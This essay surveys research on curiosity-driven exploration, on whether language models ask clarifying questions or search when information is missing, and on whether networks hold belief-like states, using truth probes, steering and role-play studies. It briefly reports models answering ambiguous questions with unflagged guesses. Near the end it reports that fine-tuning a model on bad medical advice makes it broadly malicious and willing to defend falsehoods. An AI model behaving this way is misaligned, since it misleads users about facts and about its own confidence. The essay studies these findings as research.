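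The agent is drawn to the screen because the formula rewards prediction error. Suppose the screen turns black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. The error about what lies behind a door may start much higher, but it falls to zero once the agent has opened the door often enough. Eventually the screen gives more reward than any door in the maze. Learned features don't reliably filter out the screen, presumably because a change of channel reveals which action the agent took.

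Watching the screen is a poor example of inquiry. The agent is uncertain about the next picture, but seeing it reveals nothing about the one after that or about where the goal is. The picture has no value as information because seeing it couldn't change what the agent should do.

A curious agent with no television to watch may still be inquiring, even if it is only pursuing one more reward. A chimpanzee with a mirror is still finding things out if she finds doing so rewarding in itself. It matters more what the reward depends on. A reward based on prediction error rises with the agent's ignorance, but also with randomness in the surroundings, which no amount of looking will remove.

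Later methods try to separate prediction errors caused by noise from those the agent can reduce by learning. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces one solution back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in 1991 to reward errors that shrink over time. A screen of random pictures would then stop earning the agent rewards, because its predictions of the screen never improve. Pathak and colleagues knew of this idea but thought nobody had a practical way to measure that improvement. Other methods count how often the agent has visited a place, or estimate how much of the error comes from noise. In *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020), training pushes the features of neighbouring images together. Random pictures then have almost the same features, which makes them easy to predict.

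Even with a better reward, the agent may be unable to use what it finds. In Pathak and colleagues' design, a prediction network learns what the agent's actions lead to, but its predictions affect only the reward and are not an input to the network that chooses actions. The agent might therefore predict perfectly that a door leads to a kitchen and still not go through it when its goal becomes reaching the kitchen. It would need more training, though its skill at moving around would probably make that quicker.

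### Exploring in training and looking in use

Exploring during training is also different from seeking information after training. Suppose engineers train a cleaning robot in a single house, reward it for exploring every room, and then freeze its weights. The trained robot may drive straight to its charger without looking for anything. A second robot gets no reward for exploring, but it trains in many houses with the charger in a different place each time. It may learn to look into each room before going in, and it would still seek information this way after its weights were frozen.

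*Align While Search* (2025) describes a failure of this kind in language-model agents that search a simulated household for an object. Researchers fine-tuned an agent on recorded searches, then tested it in homes with a similar layout but the objects in different places. In 84.5 per cent of its searches, the agent went through the rooms in an order it had learned in training, and the researchers concluded that it was not adapting to what it observed. A fixed order can be sensible if nothing indicates where the object is, so it would help to know how often the agent kept to its route after seeing a clue that pointed elsewhere.

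### Choosing the right question

A language model can get missing information by asking for it. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether models could tell what to ask. Each problem lacked one fact, and the model had to choose from a list the question whose answer would make the problem solvable. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user wants to know how many are left. The model should ask how many she had to begin with, because the problem already states how many she ate.

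Some problems were school mathematics, stated in words or equations. In the logic problems, the model had to find out whether an imaginary person had a certain property, given rules such as "if Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn". The planning problems required the shortest way to rearrange some blocks whose starting positions were only partly known. In some of these, the unknown positions did not affect the best plan, so the correct choice was that no question was needed.

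The table gives the percentage of correct choices without worked examples or a request to reason step by step.

| Model | Logic | Planning | Maths in equations | Maths in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 98.0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 96.7 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 96.7 | 86.8 |

The best scores on logic and planning are well above chance, since the lists contained about 40 questions on average, though some had more than one right answer. But a simple program that searched ten steps deep scored 99.8 per cent on logic and 93.9 per cent on planning.

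In another analysis, Li and colleagues looked only at problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact. On these problems, models chose better questions in planning but hardly any better in logic. They suggested that reasoning well with complete information may not be enough for knowing what to ask. The evidence from logic is limited because the answers were only "true" or "false", and a model had to solve only one of several completed versions for a problem to count as solvable.

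Choosing a question from a list also doesn't show that a model would ask one unprompted. In a further test, the models could solve a problem or reply "not sure". About 42 per cent of the planning problems lacked a necessary fact, but GPT-4o gave that reply in 0.7 per cent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 4.6 per cent. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may choose better questions, but they wouldn't necessarily ask them unprompted.

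### Asking, searching and guessing

A model can recognise that a question is unclear and still not ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models could often identify ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, yet overwhelmingly answered such questions directly. Giving them relevant documents made them ask even less. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) told three models to ask when they were uncertain which object a description referred to, but the models often failed to ask.

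When models guess, their answers rarely indicate it. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), some questions left out what they were about, like asking who won the final without specifying which final. Models attempted 471 answers to such questions, and only 27 included a stated assumption or a note about the missing context. About half of the answers were wrong.

Like the woman who guesses because she is lazy, a model that guesses may still be uncertain. Its failure to ask might reflect what training rewarded rather than how confident it is. A good experiment therefore measures the model's uncertainty separately from its questions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) did this with a task where a helper tells a worker which piece to place. It elicited each model's beliefs about the instruction and measured how spread out they were. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 all held back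 from placing a piece more often when their beliefs were more spread out. With pictures, GPT-5 asked a question in 22.3 per cent of the turns where the recorded worker had chosen the wrong piece, and in 11.1 per cent of the others. But GPT-5.5 asked in fewer than one turn in ten, too rarely to tell whether it asked at the right moments.

So these models hold back more when they are less certain, as the test requires. Whether they ask *enough* depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much trouble a question would cause. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) proposes a benchmark that quantifies this. A program calculates how much worse a plan could turn out if the agent left a fact unknown, and the benchmark includes facts that make no difference to the plan, to detect pointless questions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built a similar calculation into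 the agent. It compares a question's expected benefit with the burden on the user, and it did about as well as the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds, or better, in tasks that included medical diagnosis and booking flights. In this case, the model and the added calculation together weigh the questions.

Models can search the web without bothering the user, and some do so quite selectively. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, mixed textbook questions with questions about news from after the models' training, such as which metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi one day. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90 per cent of the news questions and only 1 per cent of the textbook ones. GPT-5 mini did this without being told when to search. Its accuracy on the news questions was 83 per cent with search and 37 per cent without,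 so it was using the information it found.

However, more than half of the news questions contained a word such as "recent" or a date, and almost none of the textbook questions did. On news questions without such a cue, both models did noticeably worse on a score that rewards searching and then answering correctly. They still searched selectively, but part of their apparent sensitivity to their own ignorance was sensitivity to wording. Mistral Small searched on only a fifth of the news questions and often replied that it lacked the information, although it answered correctly in 38 of the 39 cases where it did search. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which models search when they already have the answer or when no answer exists.

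Longer tasks are harder, because an agent may discover what is missing only after it has started. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defined how quick a stop had to be. Agents could ask a simulated colleague, who supplied a missing fact only if asked about it.

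Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.7 per cent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the facts at the start, but only 39.3 per cent when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.4's completion rate fell from 86 to 17.3 per cent. These drops exaggerate how rarely the agents ask for facts, because missing a single fact is enough to fail a task. Claude asked for 61 per cent of the missing facts. If it had an independent 61 per cent chance of asking for each of four facts, it would ask for all four in only 14 per cent of attempts. GPT-5.4 asked for 23 per cent of the missing facts. In the programming tasks, no model asked for more than 37 per cent.

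Exploring the database helped Claude find the gaps, and without tools for inspecting it, Claude asked about only 11 per cent of the missing facts. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, rewarding it for asking relevant questions and covering the missing facts. They report that its questions and results improved, including in a kind of task it had not trained on. This suggests the model learned more than a list of topics to ask about, even though its training consisted of pursuing a reward.

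Finding information is of little use if an agent gives it the wrong weight. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that language models choosing which experiments to run explored too little and overreacted to new data. Giving the models a tool that showed the uncertainty of each prediction only partly solved the problem.

### Games without instructions

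*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), presented in March 2026, is a set of unfamiliar games on a grid of coloured cells. The player has to find out almost everything by acting. It can press a few keys or select a cell, but it isn't told what these actions do or what counts as winning, although the prompt for language models does include "Your goal is to win." The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Random play occasionally wins a first level but almost never a later one.

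The designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed it on their first attempt. They score a level by dividing the number of actions in a good human performance by the number the system used, then squaring the result. A system that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 scores 1 per cent. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same new model, obtained with different *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to the game. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the visible notes that the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long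 histories to fit in the context.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between the harnesses suggests that much of the difficulty was in keeping and using what the model had already found out. Since the context and stored memory can be part of the learner, the two scores are for somewhat different systems.

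With the Provider Adapter harness and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not succeed by trying everything. By contrast, the winner of a 2025 preview contest scored 12.58 per cent with a network that predicted which actions would change the picture. The ARC Prize Foundation described this method as an attempt to win by chance by covering as many possibilities as it could.

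It is less clear that Astra explores in proportion to its uncertainty. The score doesn't distinguish actions that test how a game works from actions that carry out a plan, so a system that guesses the rules correctly from the first few pictures will score as well as one that tests them carefully. We could tell these apart by showing Astra a demonstration of some of the controls. If it explores in proportion to its uncertainty, it should spend fewer actions testing those controls and about as many as before testing the others.

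Exploration is also easier in these games than it often is elsewhere. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, so they contain nothing like the noisy television. A player that tries an action once in a given situation learns exactly what that action does there.

Astra's notes are the best sign that it could use its findings for a new goal. In one game, it recorded where to click to rotate a mechanism and to lengthen one of its parts, and it wrote its plan for the level separately. Unlike a record of winning moves, its notes on the controls would still be useful if the goal changed. A researcher could test this by stopping Astra after a few levels and asking it to arrange the pieces in a pattern unrelated to winning. If it needed far fewer actions than a copy that had never played, it would be using its findings for a goal it did not have while exploring.

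## Do trained systems contain states that do the work of beliefs?

If Astra could arrange the pieces of a game to suit a new goal, the natural explanation would be that it had learned how the game works and was applying what it had learned. A sceptic might reply that training had only given it many good habits. To decide between these explanations, we need to know how much we can infer about a system's internal states from its success.

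### A score for goal-directedness

Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a system if doing so helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure of how goal-directed a system is. It applies the measure to a mouse that sees a block of cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time.

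The answer depends on what we would expect from a mouse that wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues did not assume that it would always succeed. They considered a range of imaginary mice, from one that moves at random to one that never misses, and made each as random as its rate of success allows. They then picked the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one, which here is the one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The score is

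average log of the probability it gives to the real mouse's moves − log(1 ÷ number of possible moves).

With natural logarithms, this is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its consistent failure is not due to chance.

The score depends heavily on which goal we test for. Any system with fixed responses is perfectly directed at producing those responses, so scoring a language model on the goal of writing the text it writes would be uninformative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a low score may mean only that we have not thought of the right goal.

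A high score is not much evidence of belief either. A reflex that turned the mouse towards the smell of cheese would get the full 0.69, and so would a thermostat in a similar test with two possible actions. A high score shows that a goal predicts the behaviour, but a simple link between stimulus and movement might predict it just as well.

### What success at many goals implies

A reflex is less likely to be enough for a system that can pursue many different multi-step goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a system that does this well enough must have learned how its environment works.

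The theorem treats the environment as a set of states. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with some probability P, and a *world model* here is an estimate of these probabilities with limited error. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal.

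The goals can be sequences of steps, or choices between sequences. For instance, a robot might have to repair a machine by carrying out certain steps in order, or find an engineer and tell her the machine is broken. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

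To recover the world model, we give the agent either-or goals and see which option it chooses. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. We tell it to push ten times and aim for either more than *k* openings or *k* or fewer. Its first move must show which result it is aiming for. If it always picks the likelier one, it will choose "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 6 and "*k* or fewer" from 7 onwards. We can then infer from where it switches that the door opens on about seven pushes in ten, without looking at the door.

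Richens and colleagues proved that the error of such an estimate P̂ is limited as follows:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. Even an agent with only a quarter of the best possible chance of success at depth 201 would reveal the probability to within 0.1. For very rare events, an error of this size can be many times larger than the probability, so the agent may have almost no information about them.

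Real agents rarely meet the theorem's standard of competence for every goal, so Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model was still accurate on average, and it was more accurate for agents that could handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment. It also covers agents that act partly at random, though these yield a less accurate estimate.

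The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. If a robot can push only one of two doors, and only once, its choice shows at most which door is more likely to open. It would choose the same door whether the chances were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at all one-step goals without its choices revealing anything definite about the probabilities. A system can therefore pursue these goals without a world model.

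### Why a world model may still not be a belief

In the theorem's title, "contain" means only that *we* can work out how the door behaves from the agent's choices. Nothing in the agent has to work it out. If an enormous table listed the right move for every history and goal, we could query the table in the same way as the robot and recover the same model. Richens and colleagues state that they have not shown that an agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows.

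Beliefs can be false, but the method also recovers the true probabilities rather than the agent's view of them. If a robot behaved as though the door were stiffer than it is, it would do badly at some goals, and under the theorem it would only count as less competent. Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, and the same questions recover that model even if it is wrong. This is closer to belief, but it assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

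A fox also has beliefs about the present state of the world, not only about how it changes. She believes that the rabbit is in the left burrow now, though she can't see it. In the original theorem the agent sees everything, so it never needs a belief like this. It also never needs to revise its model, because the probabilities stay the same. An animal that never learned could therefore meet every condition of the theorem if its world suited it.

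### Reading information from a network

Researchers can examine the internal states of a neural network. Each layer of a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a given piece of information from these activations. To build one for truth, researchers run the model on hundreds of true and false statements and record its activations at the end of each. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the statement as true if the total is above a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the probe classifies most of the statements correctly. The weights then define a direction in the space of possible activations along which true statements tend to lie further than false ones.

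If the probe also works on new statements, the activations contain information that distinguishes true statements from false ones. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. A botanist can tell from a wide ring that a tree had a good year, but the tree doesn't use that information. The probe may also have found something that merely correlates with truth, such as whether a statement is widely believed.

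### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, asked what else a state would need. They thought that the usual ways of finding out what people believe, such as offering them bets, work badly on language models, which cannot collect their winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can inspect and alter every number in a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein proposed standards for its internal states:

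- *Accuracy.* What we read from the state should mostly be true on subjects where we expect the model to be right. Otherwise, its beliefs would not help to explain its success.
- *Coherence.* The readings should fit together. If the model represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup" and the opposite for the negation.
- *Uniformity.* The same method of reading should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
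- *Use.* The model should tend to use the state as one uses a belief when it produces its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat all of these requirements as matters of degree. They include uniformity, meaning that a model tracks truth the same way across subjects, partly for researchers' benefit. They accept that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense.

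A state can do well on one standard without being a belief. The computer scientists Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were over 80 per cent accurate on common facts, but the statements they used included no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. Coherence alone is not enough either, because "most Westerners believe this" is roughly as coherent a property as "this is true". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the failure with negation depends more on the language model being probed than on the use of probes.

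Later work has found partial coherence. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), larger models passed more checks on whether their answers to related questions were consistent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little *exact* coherence in the probabilities its probes read, and argues for measuring how far they depart from it instead of abandoning the idea. Exact coherence would be too strict a requirement, since people don't meet it either.

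A state could meet all four standards without ever responding to new evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss whether a model's beliefs should change sensibly over time, but leave the question open until methods improve.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) provides some evidence on this question. Three language models played games with hidden information. In one game, both players repeatedly chose A or B, and the model had to work out from past rounds how often its opponent chose each. Probes, which are classifiers trained on the models' activations, usually identified the hidden facts more accurately than the models did when asked. Similar classifiers trained on the raw history of the game did much worse at the harder inferences, so the probes were not doing all of the inference themselves.

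The researchers also compared the change in the decoded probabilities after each move with the change Bayes' rule required. Early on, the two matched fairly well. By the tenth round of the A-or-B game, the correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value and the decoded changes had become too small, so these states respond to evidence, but less as it accumulates.

### Changing the state and watching the behaviour

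The best way to test whether a model uses a state as a belief is to alter the state and see whether the output changes as it would if the belief had changed. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a user about to go out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose we shift the model's activations in a chosen direction, a technique known as *steering*, so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" reads as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state.

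Sobotka and colleagues steered their models towards a different view of the opponent. In about 70 per cent of trials of the A-or-B game, against 50 per cent by chance, this moved the models' choices closer to those they made against an opponent who fitted that view. In a version of poker, the result for one model was no better than chance. The models also played much worse than the information decoded from them allowed. A program that chose the best reply to the probe's output would have outscored the model in about 95 per cent of games.

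The models seem to contain the information but mostly not use it. This conclusion is tentative, partly because the models had to answer with a single letter and so could not reason in writing. The researchers also steered along the direction that the probe had learned, which *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports is a poor choice. In earlier studies of truthfulness, steering along the probe's direction worked less well than steering along the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. A direction that is good for reading a state can be bad for changing it, so the weak effects may understate how much the models use the information.

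*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes cases where a language model's activations contained two competing beliefs and the model acted on one. When the researchers amplified the other, the model's decision shifted towards it significantly more often than chance.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) predicts the size of such effects. On its account, each further step in a direction multiplies the odds that the model gives to an idea by the same factor. If one step doubles the odds, a probability of 0.2 rises to 0.33, then 0.5, 0.67 and 0.8, tracing part of an S-shaped curve. The researchers found such a curve when they steered models towards a persona. The result fits a change in degree of belief, but it would also fit any steady push towards one of two outputs,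 because a language model converts its scores into probabilities by a similar curve.

Showing that a state has effects is not enough to show that it has the effects of a *belief*. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) raises this problem for emotions. It applies Herrmann and Levinstein's standards to emotion-like states in language models and concludes that steering shows only a weak kind of use, since the states might lack the wider role that emotions play.

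To test whether a state works as a belief, we can hold it fixed and vary the agent's goal. Suppose we steer an agent in a text game towards "the key is in the coat". The agent should search the coat if its goal is to get the key, and lead a thief away from the coat if its goal is to keep him from finding the key. A steering direction that only made the word "coat" more likely would not produce this pattern. None of the steering experiments above tested one altered state against opposite goals, and we would learn more from such a test than from another demonstration that steering changes the output.

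### Is a network one mechanism or many?

Bennett developed his unity condition for animals and simple machines, so the following application to networks is not his own view. A network seems to fail the condition because it uses a single calculation to get from any text to the probabilities of what comes next.

But the calculation is not a mechanistic generalisation in Bennett's sense, because two pages of input text can differ in thousands of ways, not just in a few parameters. Calling all the inputs strings of symbols doesn't make them similar enough, any more than calling everything an animal senses a pattern of nerve impulses, and all its behaviour muscle contraction, would make its behaviour mechanistic in this sense. By contrast, a short rule covered everything the infotaxis searcher did.

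"It predicts the next word" is also a short description, but it describes what training rewarded, not which inputs lead to which outputs. "It gets food" describes a hunting animal in much the same way.

Whether a network meets the condition therefore depends on the behaviour we look at. A small network that steers a robot towards a light probably fails, even if it contains thousands of weights, because the light's position explains what the robot does. The agent clearing a full disk is more likely to meet it. It might learn that the disk is full from a log, an error message or a user's complaint, and make room by deleting files, compressing them or moving them elsewhere. In each case, the agent has evidence that the disk is full and does something likely to free up space.

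Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested something close to Bennett's condition, although they did not set out to. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, transcripts of the party game Werewolf in which one player might secretly be the werewolf, and pairs of conditions in social science experiments. They asked for 16 different responses to each case. Some were probabilities, and others were decisions, such as whether to vote a player out or accept a bet at 2 to 1.

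If a model acts on a single degree of belief, one hidden number for each case should predict all 16 responses. Smolin and Wilder estimated this number from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They remained accurate for kinds of decision, and even areas, not used to fit the statistical model. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable.

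These results are good evidence of unity on the output side, because the same number predicts different choices as the payoffs change, which is how a belief should combine with desires. The evidence about inputs is more mixed. A patient's record contains a limited set of measurements, and a simple formula might turn them into a risk. Such a formula is much harder to imagine for Werewolf, where players argue, accuse and lie, yet the method worked there too. However, the prompt told the models what to aim for, so they did not supply their own desires.

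The unity condition alone might not exclude a giant table of memorised answers. The table would contain a vast number of separate links, so no single generalisation would cover them, and training would explain why they all lead to good answers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that memorisation explains some of what language models do and that genuine representations explain the rest. It adds that behaviour alone can't settle with certainty which is at work in a given case, though altering the network's internal states can help. The limit that Bennett suspected on a believer's inner workings may matter here.

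### The case for beliefs in language models

Some sceptics argue that a language model cannot know or believe anything, because it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but tracking the truth helped them do so. It might also help a model predict text.

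The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Levinstein discuss this question in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). *The MASK Benchmark* cites them for the view that a language model's internal models of the world could be a source of beliefs in a meaningful sense. Its examples include Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of Othello games that maintains an internal representation of the board, and the Llama 2 models, which represent places and times in a structured way. Unlike the world models in the theorem, these representations are in the activations, so researchers can test whether the network uses them. A board position is also a fact about how things are now, like the fact that the rabbit is in the left burrow.

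*AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a stronger claim about language *agents*, which keep their information and plans as written text. On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory, beliefs are sentences in an inner language that cause behaviour because of what they mean. If an agent's note "the log is unreliable" leads it to check the disk, the note seems to fit this description, with English as the inner language. *AI Wellbeing* argues that many other theories also allow such agents to have beliefs. It grants that one kind may not. On that kind of theory, beliefs are whatever states play the detailed roles that psychology discovers in humans, and an agent's inner workings are very unlike ours.

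In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a research programme for finding out what beliefs, if any, these systems have. Its central challenge is *thought logging*, which means building a system that takes a full description of an AI system's workings, perhaps with facts about its surroundings, and lists what the AI believes, wants and so on over time. An extended log could include the AI's reasons and the mechanisms behind each state. Chalmers is open to listing attitudes that only resemble ours, so researchers could build the log without first agreeing on what belief is.

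Producing a thought log would require much more than today's probes. Researchers use a probe to test for content they have already chosen, but for a thought log they would need a method that identifies the content without being told what to look for. Stich's problem with Fido would also arise, since a network's states might not match any sentence in our language.

### Playing a character

A language model can assert that the Earth goes round the Sun and, a minute later, deny it in the voice of Aristotle. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) treated everything such a model says as role-play. They distinguished the *simulator*, which is the network together with the process that generates text from it, from the characters it produces. They argued that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, though a character can seem to have them if the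 model plays it convincingly. In their view, the helpful assistant is also a character with no true self behind it, because the model's output is "role-play all the way down".

Shanahan later noted in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that this framing lets us describe models in human terms fairly safely. We can say the assistant thinks the shop is shut, much as we say Hamlet thinks Polonius is the king.

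An actor who plays Aristotle keeps his own beliefs on stage. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for similarly stable beliefs in language models. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras, and collected falsehoods that each character would have accepted, such as Darwin's that light travels through an invisible "aether". They used truth probes to score the model's activations on a scale where the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1.

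When a prompt told the model to play a character, it always identified itself as that character, but its representation of what was true hardly changed. The same was true after light fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, which raised the falsehoods by only 0.05. The researchers then wrote a falsehood the character would accept into the fine-tuned model's answer and asked whether it was sure, adding that many experts disagreed. The model stood by the falsehood 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for truths the character would also have accepted. It often withdrew the falsehood while staying in character.

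Deeper training had larger effects. After a longer procedure for instilling a character, the model defended the character's false beliefs 62 per cent of the time, and the probe score rose by 0.12. The researchers also trained a model on bad medical advice, which tends to make models malicious in general. It defended 56 per cent of false statements on a range of subjects, and its representation of falsehoods about historical atrocities moved by 0.28. These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different sets of statements.

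Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might measure how plausible or likely a statement is rather than whether the model treats it as true. But the probe scores also weakly predicted which claims the model would defend. When playing Darwin, the model still distinguishes what is true from what Darwin would say, as an actor does. This supports Shanahan's point that assertions made in a role need not express beliefs, but it counts against the idea that there is nothing but roles.

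The distinction is not always so stable. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or vice versa. This happened to statements related to the conversation, while representations of general information mostly stayed the same. Steering in the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. The paper suggests that the model may be taking on a role that the conversation calls for. If so, some roles change the model's internal representations more than a prompt to play Darwin does.

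Playing a role may also be closer to having beliefs than it sounds. Shanahan and colleagues conceded that the distinction between role-playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot" once a model can act on the world, for instance by sending emails. An agent might delete files only because it is playing a careful system administrator. But if a state that represents the disk as full leads it to delete them, and it stops when it finds the disk half empty, that state functions much like a belief within the role.

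It may then be wrong to look for a single believer. Smolin and Wilder let models reason about a case for a while, then made several copies of the conversation and measured the beliefs of each copy separately. They found that a model's beliefs changed considerably as it reasoned, so it is sometimes useful to attribute a belief to one running copy rather than to the whole network. Two copies of the same network might read the same game of Werewolf, reason differently, and come to suspect different players. Each copy would have its own belief about who the werewolf is, but both would rely on the same weights for what a werewolf is and how the game works.
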